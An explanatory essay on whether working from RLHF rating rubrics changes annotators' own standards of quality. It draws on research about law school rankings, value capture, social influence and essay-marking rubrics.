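# Do Rating Rubrics Reshape the Values of Human Feedback Annotators?

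## What do annotators do with a rubric, and what would count as a change in their values?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' outputs. Developers use it when they cannot specify in code what makes an answer good. The people who make these judgments, either as paid workers or as study participants, are called annotators. Many of them work from a rubric, a written set of criteria for what counts as a good answer, often with points or weights.

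A rubric only partly describes a good answer. An annotator who works with one for weeks may follow it without changing her own view of what makes an answer good, or she may come to believe that a good answer is whatever earns the points. The difference matters for her and for the AI, since models learn from what annotators submit. Most of the relevant research comes from sociology, exam scoring and laboratory psychology rather than AI, and applying it requires a clear idea of what annotation involves.

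### From a judgment to a trained model

Training begins with a prompt, such as a user's question. The language model writes two or more candidate responses, and an annotator picks the better one. Two responses to one prompt, with the annotator's choice between them, make a preference pair. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such pairs to predict which response people will prefer. It assigns every response a number, r, and in the standard formulation (the Bradley–Terry model) the gap between two numbers fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B:

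P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The predicted chance that an annotator prefers one response over another is 50% if their r values are equal, and about 88% if the first response's r is higher by 2. Developers adjust the reward model until these predictions fit the annotators' choices. They then train the language model further to produce responses with a high r. During this training, the reward model is used in place of the annotators to score responses that no person has read.

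Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, that the method works because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The preferred response only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Developers usually buy the judgments from a vendor. They agree with the vendor on detailed instructions, including priorities and edge cases, and the vendor delivers the data in weekly batches, the first of which are used partly for calibration.

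Annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The reward model trained on every pair within a ranking, so one ranking of nine responses provided 36 pairs. OpenAI had picked these annotators partly because their rankings agreed with those of its own researchers. Annotators may therefore share a developer's standards before they start work, so their agreement with the developer at the end of a project is not necessarily an effect of the project.

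### What a rubric looks like

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a rubric as a list of criteria, each with a weight. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and in the simplest case the score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met. A choice between two responses is a single comparison that doesn't record which criterion decided it.

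Real rubrics can be long. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write rubrics for 1,100 questions in law and finance. Each rubric has 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria, weighted from −10 for a severe error to +10 for something indispensable.

Projects differ in how much they prescribe. The strictest instructions here, in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), ask annotators for a yes-or-no label on a single rubric item and tell them not to score the output's overall quality. Mercor, a company that supplies annotators, has a looser template, *Example RLHF guidelines*, which asks them to rank responses by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order, and explain any trade-offs. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) defined four dimensions of quality for its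 16 annotators but set no weights, because the researchers wanted to see how people trade the dimensions off. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) observes that many protocols leave the criteria even vaguer, especially when the annotators are experts, and rely on the reward model to infer what mattered.

A project that asks only for an overall preference can still teach annotators a standard. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had more than 6,400 annotators rate pairs of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). Annotators from one vendor mostly gave firm ratings near −2 or +2, while those from another clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to judge more strongly, or that the second vendor's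 prompts may have been easier.

### Responses A and B

Suppose a gardener asks a chatbot why the lower leaves of her tomato plants are turning yellow, and what to do. Response A is a confident diagnosis of nitrogen shortage, with an account of how the shortage yellows the leaves and four steps for feeding the plants, in 170 words. Response B is shorter. It lists three causes that fit the description (nitrogen shortage, overwatering and a fungal disease), admits that the description cannot settle which is at work, and offers two quick checks that would. An annotator scores both with this rubric:

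| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a plausible cause | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gives at least three steps the gardener can take | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Explains how the cause turns leaves yellow | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Stays under 150 words | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **9** | **5** |

A scores 9 points and B scores 5. Yet B is the better answer, because feeding the plants won't help if the gardener has overwatered them, and A gives her no reason to doubt that she should feed them. B is candid about its uncertainty, which no criterion scores. Candour is here an off-rubric quality, meaning one that makes a response better or worse without affecting its score.

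Whether a quality is off-rubric depends on the rubric. B trails by 5 points to 9, so a fifth criterion for candour would make B win if it were worth more than 4 points. The PRBench rubrics do include a category for handling uncertainty. Some rubrics also leave out explicit requirements of the prompt. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), a catalogue of rubric faults, gives the example of a prompt that asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, and a rubric that awards 10 points for professional tone and 5 for grammar and spelling.

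Rubric scores and overall judgments can diverge sharply even when the same professionals give both. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to assess AI-written legal work generated at three levels of quality. The lawyers scored the work with an expert rubric on some tasks and chose the better of two pieces on others. Their choices had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order of quality, where 1 is perfect agreement, while their rubric scores had one of only 0.150. Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers recognise qualities, such as persuasive force, that are hard to list in advance. But these rubrics may have suited the task badly, and by one estimate about two-thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better work was associated with its greater length. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the two methods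 can disagree than that the lawyers' overall judgment was sounder.

### Four things that could happen to the annotator

An annotator might have chosen B before seeing the rubric, though not every annotator would. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched several older preference datasets and found expressions of uncertainty in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, a small but statistically significant difference. A reward model trained on these datasets gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. Such counts cannot show whether the annotators themselves disliked hedging or were following someone else's guidelines.

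The annotator who starts out favouring B could respond to the rubric in four ways. She may ignore it and mark B as better. She may comply, applying the rubric during the task without changing her own standards. The rubric may carry over, so that she keeps using its criteria in later judgments without being asked. Or she may internalise it, lastingly adopting its criteria as her own idea of quality. In each case, her choices between pairs like A and B would be as follows.

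| Outcome | Scoring with the rubric | Choosing freely soon after | Choosing freely months later, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | B | B | B |
| Compliance | A | B | B |
| Carry-over | A | A | B |
| Internalisation | A | A | A |

To show that an annotator ignored a rubric, a researcher needs scores that depart from it and some evidence that the annotator understood it, since a misreading produces the same scores. To show compliance, the researcher needs to observe the annotator's judgments both with the rubric and without it. The JudgmentBench study comes close to providing both observations. Its lawyers alternated between using a rubric and choosing freely from task to task, and using a rubric on one task did not stop them from identifying the better work on the next. However, each task had its own rubric, so the lawyers had no single set of criteria to absorb.

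Carry-over means that an annotator who is free to choose still decides by the rubric's criteria. Internalisation requires more, because carry-over can be mere habit. An annotator who has counted steps for a month may keep counting them and prefer A, yet agree when a friend asks that B was the more useful answer. The case for internalisation is strong only if her preference for A lasts, survives reflection, appears in settings unrelated to the job, and comes with reasons she gives as her own.

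### Why the scores cannot settle it

Three of the four rows in the table begin with A. An annotator who merely complies with the rubric and one who has internalised it submit the same scores, so collecting more of these scores won't help in telling them apart.

Working conditions make the difficulty worse by rewarding compliance, whatever the annotator thinks. The rater manual for *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of AI advice, includes the warning "Annotation that does not follow these guidelines will not be accepted." Researchers also filter what annotators submit. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) kept a preference pair only where a human check against a rubric agreed with the automatic score. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings of each item that agreed best and discarded the outliers. The ratings of an annotator who stood by B might therefore be missing from the finished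 dataset, which will tend to show more agreement than there was among the annotators.

Written reasons do not solve the problem if annotators write them on the job. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier dataset in the same series as Wang and colleagues' work, a language model sorted annotators' justifications for their choices. Factors close to the attributes in the guidelines appeared in 90.1% of them, and matters of style in only 5.9%. The paper plausibly attributes this to its guidance, but annotators who believed in the guidelines would write much the same justifications as annotators who knew what the client wanted to read.

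Social psychologists faced this problem long before RLHF. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) revisits a model of social influence that he developed in the 1950s, which distinguishes compliance, identification and internalisation. People comply to gain a reward or avoid a punishment, and they do so only where the person with power over them can observe it. Through identification, they accept a view to maintain a relationship or role that matters to them, and act on it when they have that role in mind. They internalise a view because it fits their own values, and act on it whenever those values are relevant.

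In his experiment, Black college freshmen each heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker had power over rewards, one was attractive, one was credible, and one had none of these advantages. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker in mind but not watching, and one with neither. The powerful speaker shifted opinions only under surveillance. The attractive speaker's influence lasted as long as students had him in mind, and the credible speaker's influence persisted without either condition.

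Hearing one recording is very different from weeks of paid scoring, but the design includes a measurement out of the employer's sight, which rubric scores lack. It also shows why the employer should not be the one to take that measurement. An annotator who thinks of herself as a professional evaluator may apply the rubric whenever a familiar platform sends her a task, and drop it when she is choosing for herself. An annotation project can combine several kinds of influence, since the client controls the pay and recognised experts may have written the rubric. Strict enforcement might protect an annotator's own standards. In an earlier Kelman experiment, schoolchildren under strong pressure to endorse a message about comic books conformed the most in their essays, but those with more freedom changed their attitudes more.

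### Change from what?

This assumes that the annotator already had a view of A and B. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often have no view, or form one on the spot from whatever the task draws their attention to. In one dataset they examined, a single annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Many judgments are steadier than that, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably hold stable preferences where one response is clearly better. But if an annotator's ratings vary this much without any rubric, a difference between her answers before and after a project may not reflect any change in her values.

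A baseline for an annotator's values needs repeated measurements, and even consistent answers can mislead. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every test of consistency while judging something other than what the researchers intended. A rubric may also create a view where the annotator had no settled one. That would influence her values without replacing a standard she already held.

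### Learning and simplification

Some lasting changes are improvements. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, participants played 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI agent whose confident answers were right and whose hedged answers were wrong, and they received feedback after every round. In the early rounds they relied on 94% of the confident answers and 7% of the hedged ones, and after about 20 rounds they relied on 99% and nearly 1%. Because the trivia questions had correct answers, this change in the players' judgment was clearly an improvement.

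A rubric can teach in the same way. The annotator may start to notice whether advice contains steps that a person can follow, which she had never noticed before. Months later, she might choose A over B because the missing steps in B now matter more to her, even though she cares about candour as much as ever. So even the last column of the table cannot show that her idea of quality has narrowed. A better test is to give her two responses that earn equal points under the rubric, one candid and the other overconfident. If she still picks the candid one, the rubric has added to what she notices. If she used to prefer candour and now has no preference, the rubric's list has replaced part of her own standard, a simplification of the kind the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture.

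Annotators often have no fact to check themselves against, as the trivia players did. A botanist can settle whether the tomato plants lack nitrogen, but no expert can settle in the same way how to weigh brevity against warmth. On such questions, a researcher can measure whether an annotator has stopped responding to a quality she used to care about, but to call that change learning, the researcher also has to take a position on what a good answer is.

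## Why might scoring with a simplified measure change the scorer?

Sociologists use the term reactivity for the ways people change because someone is measuring or evaluating them. It began as a warning to researchers that their subjects may behave differently under observation. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder based a theory of public measures, such as rankings, on it, and C. Thi Nguyen drew on their findings for his account of value capture. These writers discuss law schools, fitness trackers and wine rather than annotation, but they explain how a simplified measure could affect a person's judgment as well as the scores she gives.

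### Turning qualities into points

Commensuration means comparing different things on a common metric. In the gardener's tomato question, for example, the annotator scores responses A and B by reading both in full, keeping four facts about each, and discarding everything else, including B's candour.

The rubric then puts the remaining facts on one scale. If it gives 3 points for practical steps and 1 for brevity, steps count exactly three times as much as brevity, which hardly anyone would have believed before seeing the weights. The scale also reduces the difference in kind between A and B to a difference of four points.

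Finally, the annotator's attention shifts. She looks for steps because she has to enter a number for them. After several hundred responses, she may notice steps before she understands what the answer is about, while nothing in the task prompts her to think about candour. Unlike the discarding and scaling, which happen on the form, this shift happens in the annotator, so it could outlast the job.

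The classic case is the annual ranking of American law schools by the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. For years its formula had four parts, which Espeland (2016), in *Reverse Engineering and Emotional Attachments as Mechanisms Mediating the Effects of Quantification*, lists with their weights:

Score = 0.40 × reputation + 0.25 × selectivity + 0.20 × job placement + 0.15 × faculty resources

The magazine standardised each school's figures, weighted and added them, and rescaled the totals so that the top school received 100. Espeland stresses that such weights are conventions. The staff who created the ranking had no training in statistics or education. Yet she argues that people who take the formula apart tend to find logical connections between parts that somebody simply added together. An annotator could similarly come up with good reasons for a rubric's weights, even if they were chosen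 without any.

### What the ranking did to law schools

Espeland and Sauder's study of the ranking drew on 136 interviews. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), a published conversation about that work, Espeland recalls that the topic appealed to her partly because rankings were still new. People with long careers in the schools could describe life before and after rankings. The account of life before rankings therefore relies on memory, and several schools refused to let the researchers in.

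The study identified two mechanisms of reactivity. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy. When a school drops in the ranking, strong applicants go elsewhere, its new students' test scores fall, and the next ranking confirms the drop. This has no direct equivalent when an annotator scores a pair of responses, because the responses are already written and their scores cannot change them.

The other mechanism is commensuration, which mainly affects how people think. It changes what they notice, compare and treat as equivalent. Once a school has a ranking formula, for instance, its managers can compare the admissions office with the careers office by how much each contributes to the rank. A person who scores other people's work can be influenced in this way too.

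Espeland's interviews contain plenty of evidence that people's working lives had come to centre on their school's ranking. One dean, whose school had fallen out of the top 50, described careful study of which parts of the ranking formula counted most and which were easiest to manipulate. A professor told her about a retirement party where the departing dean received a crystal number to mark the school's rise of one place.

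But few of these administrators had come to believe in the ranking. They called it "oppressive" and "loathsome", one dean likened it to a cockroach, and many seemed embarrassed by how much time they spent on it. The administrators complied on a large scale, reorganising their schools around a measure they thought was bad.

An institution can also shift towards a metric because its staff change, without anyone changing their mind. Sauder told Ossandón that associate deans knew of colleagues who had lost their jobs over poor numbers, and that people who were good at managing numbers were taking over these posts. The same could happen among annotators. If those who dislike a rubric leave and those who like it stay, the group's average judgment moves towards the rubric even if no individual's judgment changes. Only a study that follows the same people over time can distinguish this turnover from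 changes in individual judgment.

### Value capture

Nguyen opens with a couple who would not go to the opera with a friend on holiday because it would add too few steps to their Fitbits. He doubts they ever decided that step counts mattered more than art or friendship. The count was clearer than the other things they cared about, so it outweighed them when the couple made decisions.

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) defines value capture by three conditions. First, an agent has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, the agent is immersed in a larger setting, often an institution, that presents an explicit expression of some value, typically simplified or quantified. Third, this expression, unmodified, comes to dominate the agent's practical reasoning in the relevant domain. People who consent to this, such as those who buy a fitness tracker because they want it to motivate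 them, can be captured as fully as anyone else.

The words "unmodified" and "dominate" rule out many cases. If a friend introduces someone to jazz and she later develops her own taste in it, this is not capture, because she has adapted the values she got from outside. Using a metric as a proxy is not capture either, if the person reflects on whether it still serves her purpose. In Nguyen's example, a person wants to be fit in some complex sense, uses step counts as a daily target, and pauses after a few months to ask whether the steps are doing any good. She is still pursuing her fuller idea of fitness, because she is ready to revise or drop the target.

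This test is hard to apply to an annotator at work. She can reflect on the rubric, but she cannot revise or discard it while the client is paying her to use it. Only choices she makes when she is free to ignore the rubric could show that she has adopted its standards as her own.

Nguyen makes a similar distinction in the case of law school rankings. He attributes the behavior of administrators who chased rank against their own judgment to perverse incentives. His clear example of value capture is prospective students. Espeland and Sauder's evidence from online discussions suggests that many of them cared about rank for its own sake. Before the rankings, choosing a school pushed applicants to think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, many assumed that the aim was to get into the "best" school and that the rankings determined which school that was.

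The evidence on students is mixed. Frye and Ryan, two law professors, found that changes in a school's rank had at best a very weak positive correlation with changes in how much applicants preferred it, and often a weak negative one. They conclude that prospective students are largely indifferent to such changes. *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?* (Stake and Alexeev, 2015) presents evidence that students do respond. It cites earlier work by Sauder and Ryon Lancaster in which a rise of one place within the top 50 brought a school 19 more applications. In Stake and Alexeev's own data, the admission-test scores of a school's new students followed its position in the ranking. An applicant might ignore small movements but still be strongly influenced by the broad order. Another may follow the ranking closely only because she thinks employers will. Enrolment figures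 therefore cannot establish what students value, and rubric scores have the same limitation as evidence of what annotators value.

Nguyen describes two ways value capture can happen. A metric may replace values that someone already holds, or it may offer a shortcut to someone who has not yet worked out their values. The second is more likely for the annotators Ghafouri and colleagues describe, because they have no settled view for a rubric to replace.

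### Which form could an annotator suffer?

Capture can change how a person describes her values, or only how she applies them. In the first kind, wholesale capture, someone who entered a career for the joy of it might now say she is in it for the money. In the second, application capture, a person describes her values as she always did but uses the metric to judge what counts as fulfilling them in particular cases. Nguyen imagines an academic who would still say he cares about truth and understanding, yet judges each of his articles by its citations and the rank of the journal.

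Application capture, where scoring changes how an annotator applies her values rather than which values she states, is the more likely danger. After weeks of scoring, she would probably still say that good answers are accurate, honest and useful, rather than that they have three steps and fewer than 150 words. But the way she recognises a useful answer might change, so that she sees usefulness in A's four steps and misses it in B's two quick checks.

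If so, neither a questionnaire about her values nor an interview about general principles would detect the change. A researcher would have to watch her decide cases. Even then, application capture could be mere carry-over if she gives up her preference for A as soon as someone questions it, or something closer to internalisation if she keeps it.

Nguyen's *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from his 2026 book *The Score*, describes how easily such a confusion can clear up. A student in a large lecture offered weight loss as an objective measure of health. Nguyen asked when people started thinking that health meant weight loss, and the class laughed in shock. Some students told him afterwards that the point was obvious, but that they had needed someone to make it. They had been using weight loss as a substitute for health without endorsing it.

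He calls this kind of substitution an "objectivity bait and switch". Weight is objective, but choosing it to stand for health is a value judgment, and people tend not to look for one there. Rubric criteria often work the same way. Two annotators can count the steps in a response and get the same number, and their agreement makes the score look like a fact about quality. But someone else had already decided that steps should stand for usefulness, and that decision is open to dispute.

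Nguyen's account of how people escape value capture is less reassuring for annotators. Following the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he holds that people improve their values by trying them out and noticing how their lives go. When he took up rock climbing, he pursued harder and harder grades, as most beginners do, and it made him miserable. He switched to looking for elegant climbs and began to enjoy himself. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, he describes escaping his capture by academic rankings in a similar way. He had entered philosophy for its large questions, but he became obsessed with publishing in high-ranked journals and found himself writing work that bored him.

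An annotator doesn't see the consequences of the answers she scores. The gardener's plants may die after she takes A's advice, but the annotator won't hear about it. The feedback the annotator gets is usually about whether she applied the guidelines correctly, so she can't learn from it that the guidelines are a poor measure of good advice. Boredom isn't much of a warning either, since a person may find scoring tedious whatever the rubric contains.

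Much of Nguyen's explanation, however, depends on the pleasure of watching one's own number rise, as a Fitbit wearer does. The tomato rubric scores an answer that someone else wrote, so the annotator has no reason to want A to win. She may want a good record of agreement with the client, which gives her a motive to predict the rubric's verdict rather than to care about it.

### From the measured to the measurers

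Most of the literature is about people who are measured, such as deans, or people who use the results to make choices, such as students. Annotators differ from both groups because they produce the measurements.

Nguyen's discussion of wine includes people who do the scoring. Professional tasters who score wines out of 100 taste them without food, because a wine that is superb with roast chicken may be dull with a peppery steak, which would make the scores unstable. How well a wine goes with food is then, in effect, an off-rubric quality. Nguyen argues that winemakers responded by making big, bold wines that do well without food, and that drinkers who grow up with these wines may never learn what they are missing. But his evidence concerns producers and drinkers. He does not show that the tasters themselves stopped caring about how wine goes with food, which is what the comparison with annotators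 would require.

The closest parallel to feedback annotation in the law school research is the reputation survey. Each autumn *U.S. News* asks professors and administrators to rate every law school on a five-point scale from "marginal" to "outstanding", and separately surveys lawyers and judges. If published rankings alter the ratings these respondents give, a simplified measure has influenced the people who do the measuring.

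Richard Schmalbeck, a law professor, looked for this effect in 1998 and found little or none. Reputations among academics seemed durable whatever the magazine published. Stake, in *The Interplay Between Law School Rankings, Reputations, and Resource Allocation*, returned to the question in 2006 with a fuller set of schools and years. Professors know little about most other schools, he reasoned, so the ranking should pull their opinions towards itself. He called this an echo effect, since the magazine would be collecting its own earlier verdict as if it were fresh opinion. One of his tests used this equation:

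R(t) − R(t+1) = b₀ + b₁ × [R(t) − U(t)]

R is a school's rank by reputation among academics, U is its overall *U.S. News* rank, and t is the year. If professors rank a school 10th and the magazine ranks it 20th, a positive b₁ means the professors will tend to rank it lower the following year. For the years before 1997, Stake estimated b₁ at 0.102, so a ten-place gap closed by about one place a year. For later years, the estimate was 0.028 and not statistically significant.

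Stake had predicted the decline. As reputations approach the overall ranks, they have less room to move. The lack of a later effect could therefore mean that raters had already absorbed the ranking. A study that starts measuring annotators midway through a project could miss a change for the same reason.

A chance fluctuation can also look like an echo in this equation, because R(t) appears on both sides. If a school does unusually badly in one survey and recovers in the next, the recovery will look like a pull towards the overall rank even if no professor has read the magazine. Stake and Alexeev later used more data and a method better suited to series in which each year's value depends on the last. They again found that the published score influenced academics, and probably influenced lawyers and judges more. They attribute Schmalbeck's result to limited data.

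The effect on academics was modest. A school's overall score had to change by about 17 points out of 100 to shift its academic reputation by 0.1 in the next survey, though over five years a change of about 6 points was enough. The two studies disagree about which schools were most affected. In 2006, Stake found a stronger effect for schools that had started in the top 17. In the main analysis of 2015, the effect came from schools that had never reached the top 40, and there was no significant effect for those that had. Stake and Alexeev suggest that academics already had firm opinions of the leading schools by then, but they also warn that their method is unreliable for small groups of schools.

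Bastedo and Bowman (2010), in *U.S. News & World Report College Rankings*, found the same kind of influence on senior administrators who rated other colleges. Published rankings affected the administrators' later assessments independently of their earlier ones and of changes in the colleges' quality. On balance, the evidence favours Stake over Schmalbeck, so published rankings appear to influence raters.

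Raters do not always follow the overall ranking, however. In the 2025–26 results published by TaxProf Blog, academics put Harvard joint first, though it was sixth overall, and Berkeley joint sixth, though it was thirteenth overall.

### What the survey raters absorbed

The reputation surveys fall well short of showing that a rubric can change an annotator's values. The professors surveyed were rating institutions that many of them barely knew, so consulting a published ranking would have been reasonable. An annotator can read all of A and B. If the professors were suggestible because they knew so little, she should be less so, except on questions she cannot judge for herself, such as whether a diagnosis of nitrogen shortage is correct.

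The professors seem to have adopted the magazine's overall judgments of schools rather than its criteria. Stake and Alexeev checked whether professors were responding to the admission-test scores printed on the same page, but when the analysis included both measures, only the overall *U.S. News* score had a significant effect. A professor who thinks better of a school because it scored well has not necessarily come to believe that test scores make a good school. A rubric supplies criteria and leaves the overall judgment to the annotator, so it would have to influence annotators in a different way.

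It is also uncertain how much the change affected anything beyond survey answers. Lawyers' ratings moved with the ranking, but Stake and Alexeev found no evidence that employers responded to it in the starting salaries they paid or the proportion of graduates they hired. The lawyers surveyed may not have been the ones hiring, and salaries are a crude measure of an employer's opinion. Still, the pattern would fit if people repeated a school's reputation when asked about it but relied on other things when their own money was at stake.

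Some of the movement may not reflect opinion. Espeland reports that administrators sometimes gathered the surveys sent to their school and filled them in together to maximize its standing against close rivals. Lawyers showed a contrasting trend, with ratings that followed the ranking more closely in later years. Stake attributes this partly to a change in who the raters were, since students who had chosen their schools by rank had joined the profession.

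### When numbers provoke doubt

Espeland and Sauder also noticed that numbers can lead people to question what they represent. The deans understood the ranking's flaws in detail because they had to work with it. Tobin (2024), a law professor, uses this kind of knowledge to mock the ranking in *The Silly U.S. News Law School Rankings*. By then the magazine had cut the weight of the two reputation surveys from 40% to 25% and assigned 58% to employment and bar-exam results. Tobin drew up a "Tax Prof's Rankings" with his own weights and observed that they were no more or less valid than the official ones.

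Doubts about a metric have sometimes led to open resistance. Lat recounts in *The New U.S. News Rankings* that more than 60 law schools joined a boycott after the dean of Yale Law School called the rankings "profoundly flawed", and that the magazine changed its method in response. More often, doubters have carried on as before. Espeland remarks that many people know how little such metrics can be trusted, but that this hardly seems to reduce the metrics' power. Scepticism may protect a person's own standards without changing how she acts.

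Annotators are well placed to become sceptical of a rubric because they see it applied to one response after another, whereas an applicant sees only a finished list. Each time the rubric gives A 9 points and B 5, the annotator has a chance to notice that something is wrong. A crude rubric will often produce scores she disagrees with, but scores from a careful one, written by experts, will usually match her judgment, and she may stop checking. Espeland expects people to game a measure less, and to pursue its underlying goal more sincerely, when they regard it as legitimate. The rubrics most likely to change an annotator's values may therefore be the good ones, because she has little reason to look for their few omissions.

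Experience probably matters as well. The deans in the original interviews had often known law schools before the rankings. Sauder considers it an open empirical question whether their successors, who took the job knowing that rankings came with it, question the numbers less. An annotator who first learned to judge chatbot answers from a rubric is in a similar position to those successors, whereas a botanist who has advised gardeners for twenty years can use their own standards to see where the rubric falls short.

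## How far do raters follow a rubric while they are using it?

A rubric that raters barely follow is unlikely to change what they value. Most research on how closely raters follow rubrics comes from essay marking, where raters score students' writing much as annotators score chatbots' answers.

### Teachers who followed the rubric

In *Rubrics in the classroom*, Jeong (2015) asked five experienced English teachers at a Korean university to grade 20 short student essays without a rubric, on a six-point scale from C to A+, and to justify each grade. Grammar came up most often, in 19% of their comments, compared with 15% for whether the essay got its meaning across. The teachers then regraded five of the essays with a rubric that Jeong had designed to draw attention away from grammar. It emphasised ideas, supporting detail and the author's voice, and confined grammar and mechanics (spelling,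 punctuation and capital letters) to one of its seven criteria.

The teachers changed 18 of the 25 grades, usually by no more than a point. Four of the five shifted their attention from errors to content or organisation. One of them, whom Jeong calls Eunice, had been paying close attention to run-on sentences. With the rubric, she cared more about whether the details were well developed, and decided the run-on sentences would be easy to fix. The fifth teacher, Susan, had graded on ideas all along. Her grades rose because the rubric described the lowest grades more leniently than she would have.

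No teacher's mean grade changed significantly, but with only five essays per teacher, the test could detect only a large and consistent shift. All five means rose, by between 0.2 and 1.0 points, which would happen about one time in 32 if each mean were equally likely to rise or fall. All five teachers regraded two of the essays, and the average grades for both rose significantly, from 2.4 to 3.4 and from 2.2 to 3.4. Teachers could also change their criteria without changing a grade. Another teacher, Ben, said that a B meant something different to him under the rubric, even when he gave the same grade as before.

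Some of the 18 changes may be ordinary inconsistency, since no teacher graded the essays twice without the rubric. The teachers also regraded the essays during an interview with the rubric's designer, which would encourage anyone to follow it.

The teachers followed the rubric without being persuaded by it. Eunice thought it should give more weight to vocabulary and sentences, and two others wanted grammar to count for more. Susan said that she kept her own opinions out of her grading, and that when students receive their grades she attributes the result to the rubric rather than herself. Jeong warns against inferring from the teachers' compliance that their own standards had changed.

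### Raters who did not

Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, got a very different result. They wrote two essays answering a question about economic globalisation. One was polished but did not properly answer the question. The other answered every part of it but contained 20 errors of spelling, grammar and structure. Education students, most of them fairly new teachers, and business students each graded one of the essays out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one. The rubric gave only 10 points to mechanics, 15 to citations, and 25 each to organisation and two kinds of understanding.

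| Raters | Rubric | Polished essay | Correct essay | Polished essay's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education students | No | 79.6 | 72.8 | 6.8 |
| Education students | Yes | 68.0 | 58.5 | 9.5 |
| Business students | No | 67.8 | 73.1 | −5.3 |
| Business students | Yes | 58.4 | 59.2 | −0.8 |

Raters who followed this rubric should have scored the correct essay well above the polished one, but scores in both groups shifted towards the polished essay. The business students scored the correct essay about five points higher before they used the rubric, and almost the same as the polished one when they used it. This shift may be due to chance, since different people graded each essay and Rezaei and Lovorn did not test it, but there is no sign that the rubric corrected raters' preference for good prose.

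The raters seem to have based the separate scores on their overall impression, which psychologists call the halo effect. They marked the correct essay down for understanding as well as for mechanics. They gave the polished essay credit for citations, although it had none. At least one citation score was 22 out of a possible 15, which suggests that some raters were hardly reading the rubric.

Jeong attributes the contrast between the two studies to experience. The Korean teachers had taught for 5 to 12 years and trained regularly as raters, whereas almost none of Rezaei and Lovorn's participants had any training with the rubric they used. That is plausible, but the studies also used different rubrics and essays. Rezaei and Lovorn deliberately made style and content conflict in their essays. In ordinary student work, good writing and good answers tend to go together, so a rater who scores by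 style will look as if she is following the rubric.

### How an impression becomes a score

Raters can pay close attention to a rubric and still be guided by their impressions. For *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, Lumley (2002) recorded four trained and reliable raters thinking aloud as they marked 24 texts. The texts came from an English test that the Australian government used in immigration decisions. Its rating scale had four categories (task fulfilment, presentation, cohesion and organisation, and grammar), with a written description for each score from 0 to 5. The raters read each text, scored the categories in turn, and sometimes reviewed their scores. Of the 3,747 comments they made while scoring, 89% concerned features mentioned in the scale.

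Lumley had chosen scripts with surprising scores, and these hard cases showed how much the scale left to the raters' judgment. One task asked candidates to describe the house they would like to win in a competition, but two of them argued instead that they deserved to win it. All four raters had received training and written guidelines on this problem. One considered both texts irrelevant and gave each a 1 for task fulfilment. Another had the same objection but gave one text a 2 and the other a 3, apparently because the second was longer. A third never mentioned relevance, and the fourth raised it for only one of the texts.

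Another text was very short. It seemed to deserve a 4 for task fulfilment under the scale's wording, but the rater felt it had too few ideas, something the scale does not mention. She looked for a reason to mark it down for cohesion, then for presentation, where she settled on a couple of spelling errors. The text ended up with two 4s and two 3s. Lumley concludes that raters form an impression independently of the scale and then use its wording to justify a score. If so, the 89% partly reflects raters' duty to explain their scores in the scale's terms.

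But the scale also affected what the raters looked for. It refers to the control of cohesive devices, so three of them searched for explicit linking words and commented when they were missing. One did so even though she said the text's ideas flowed well. Lumley suggests that the raters were drawn to features they could point to because they had to justify their scores. Raters might therefore learn from a rubric to notice whatever is easiest to count, even when its author meant something subtler.

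An annotator who prefers response B in the gardener example could try to reward B's candour under another heading, as the rater of the short text did. If she generously counts B's two checks as the three steps the rubric requires, B gains 3 points and reaches 8, but response A still wins with 9. Narrow yes-or-no criteria leave her less room to do this than a scale on which she judges whether vocabulary is "generally effective".

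### Instructions for AI annotators

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2022), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues distinguished prescriptive annotation, in which people apply a standard set by someone else, from descriptive annotation, in which researchers want to record people's own views. Researchers treat disagreement between annotators as an error in the first case and as a finding in the second. A scoring rubric is prescriptive, so high agreement among the people using it may mean only that they have followed it.

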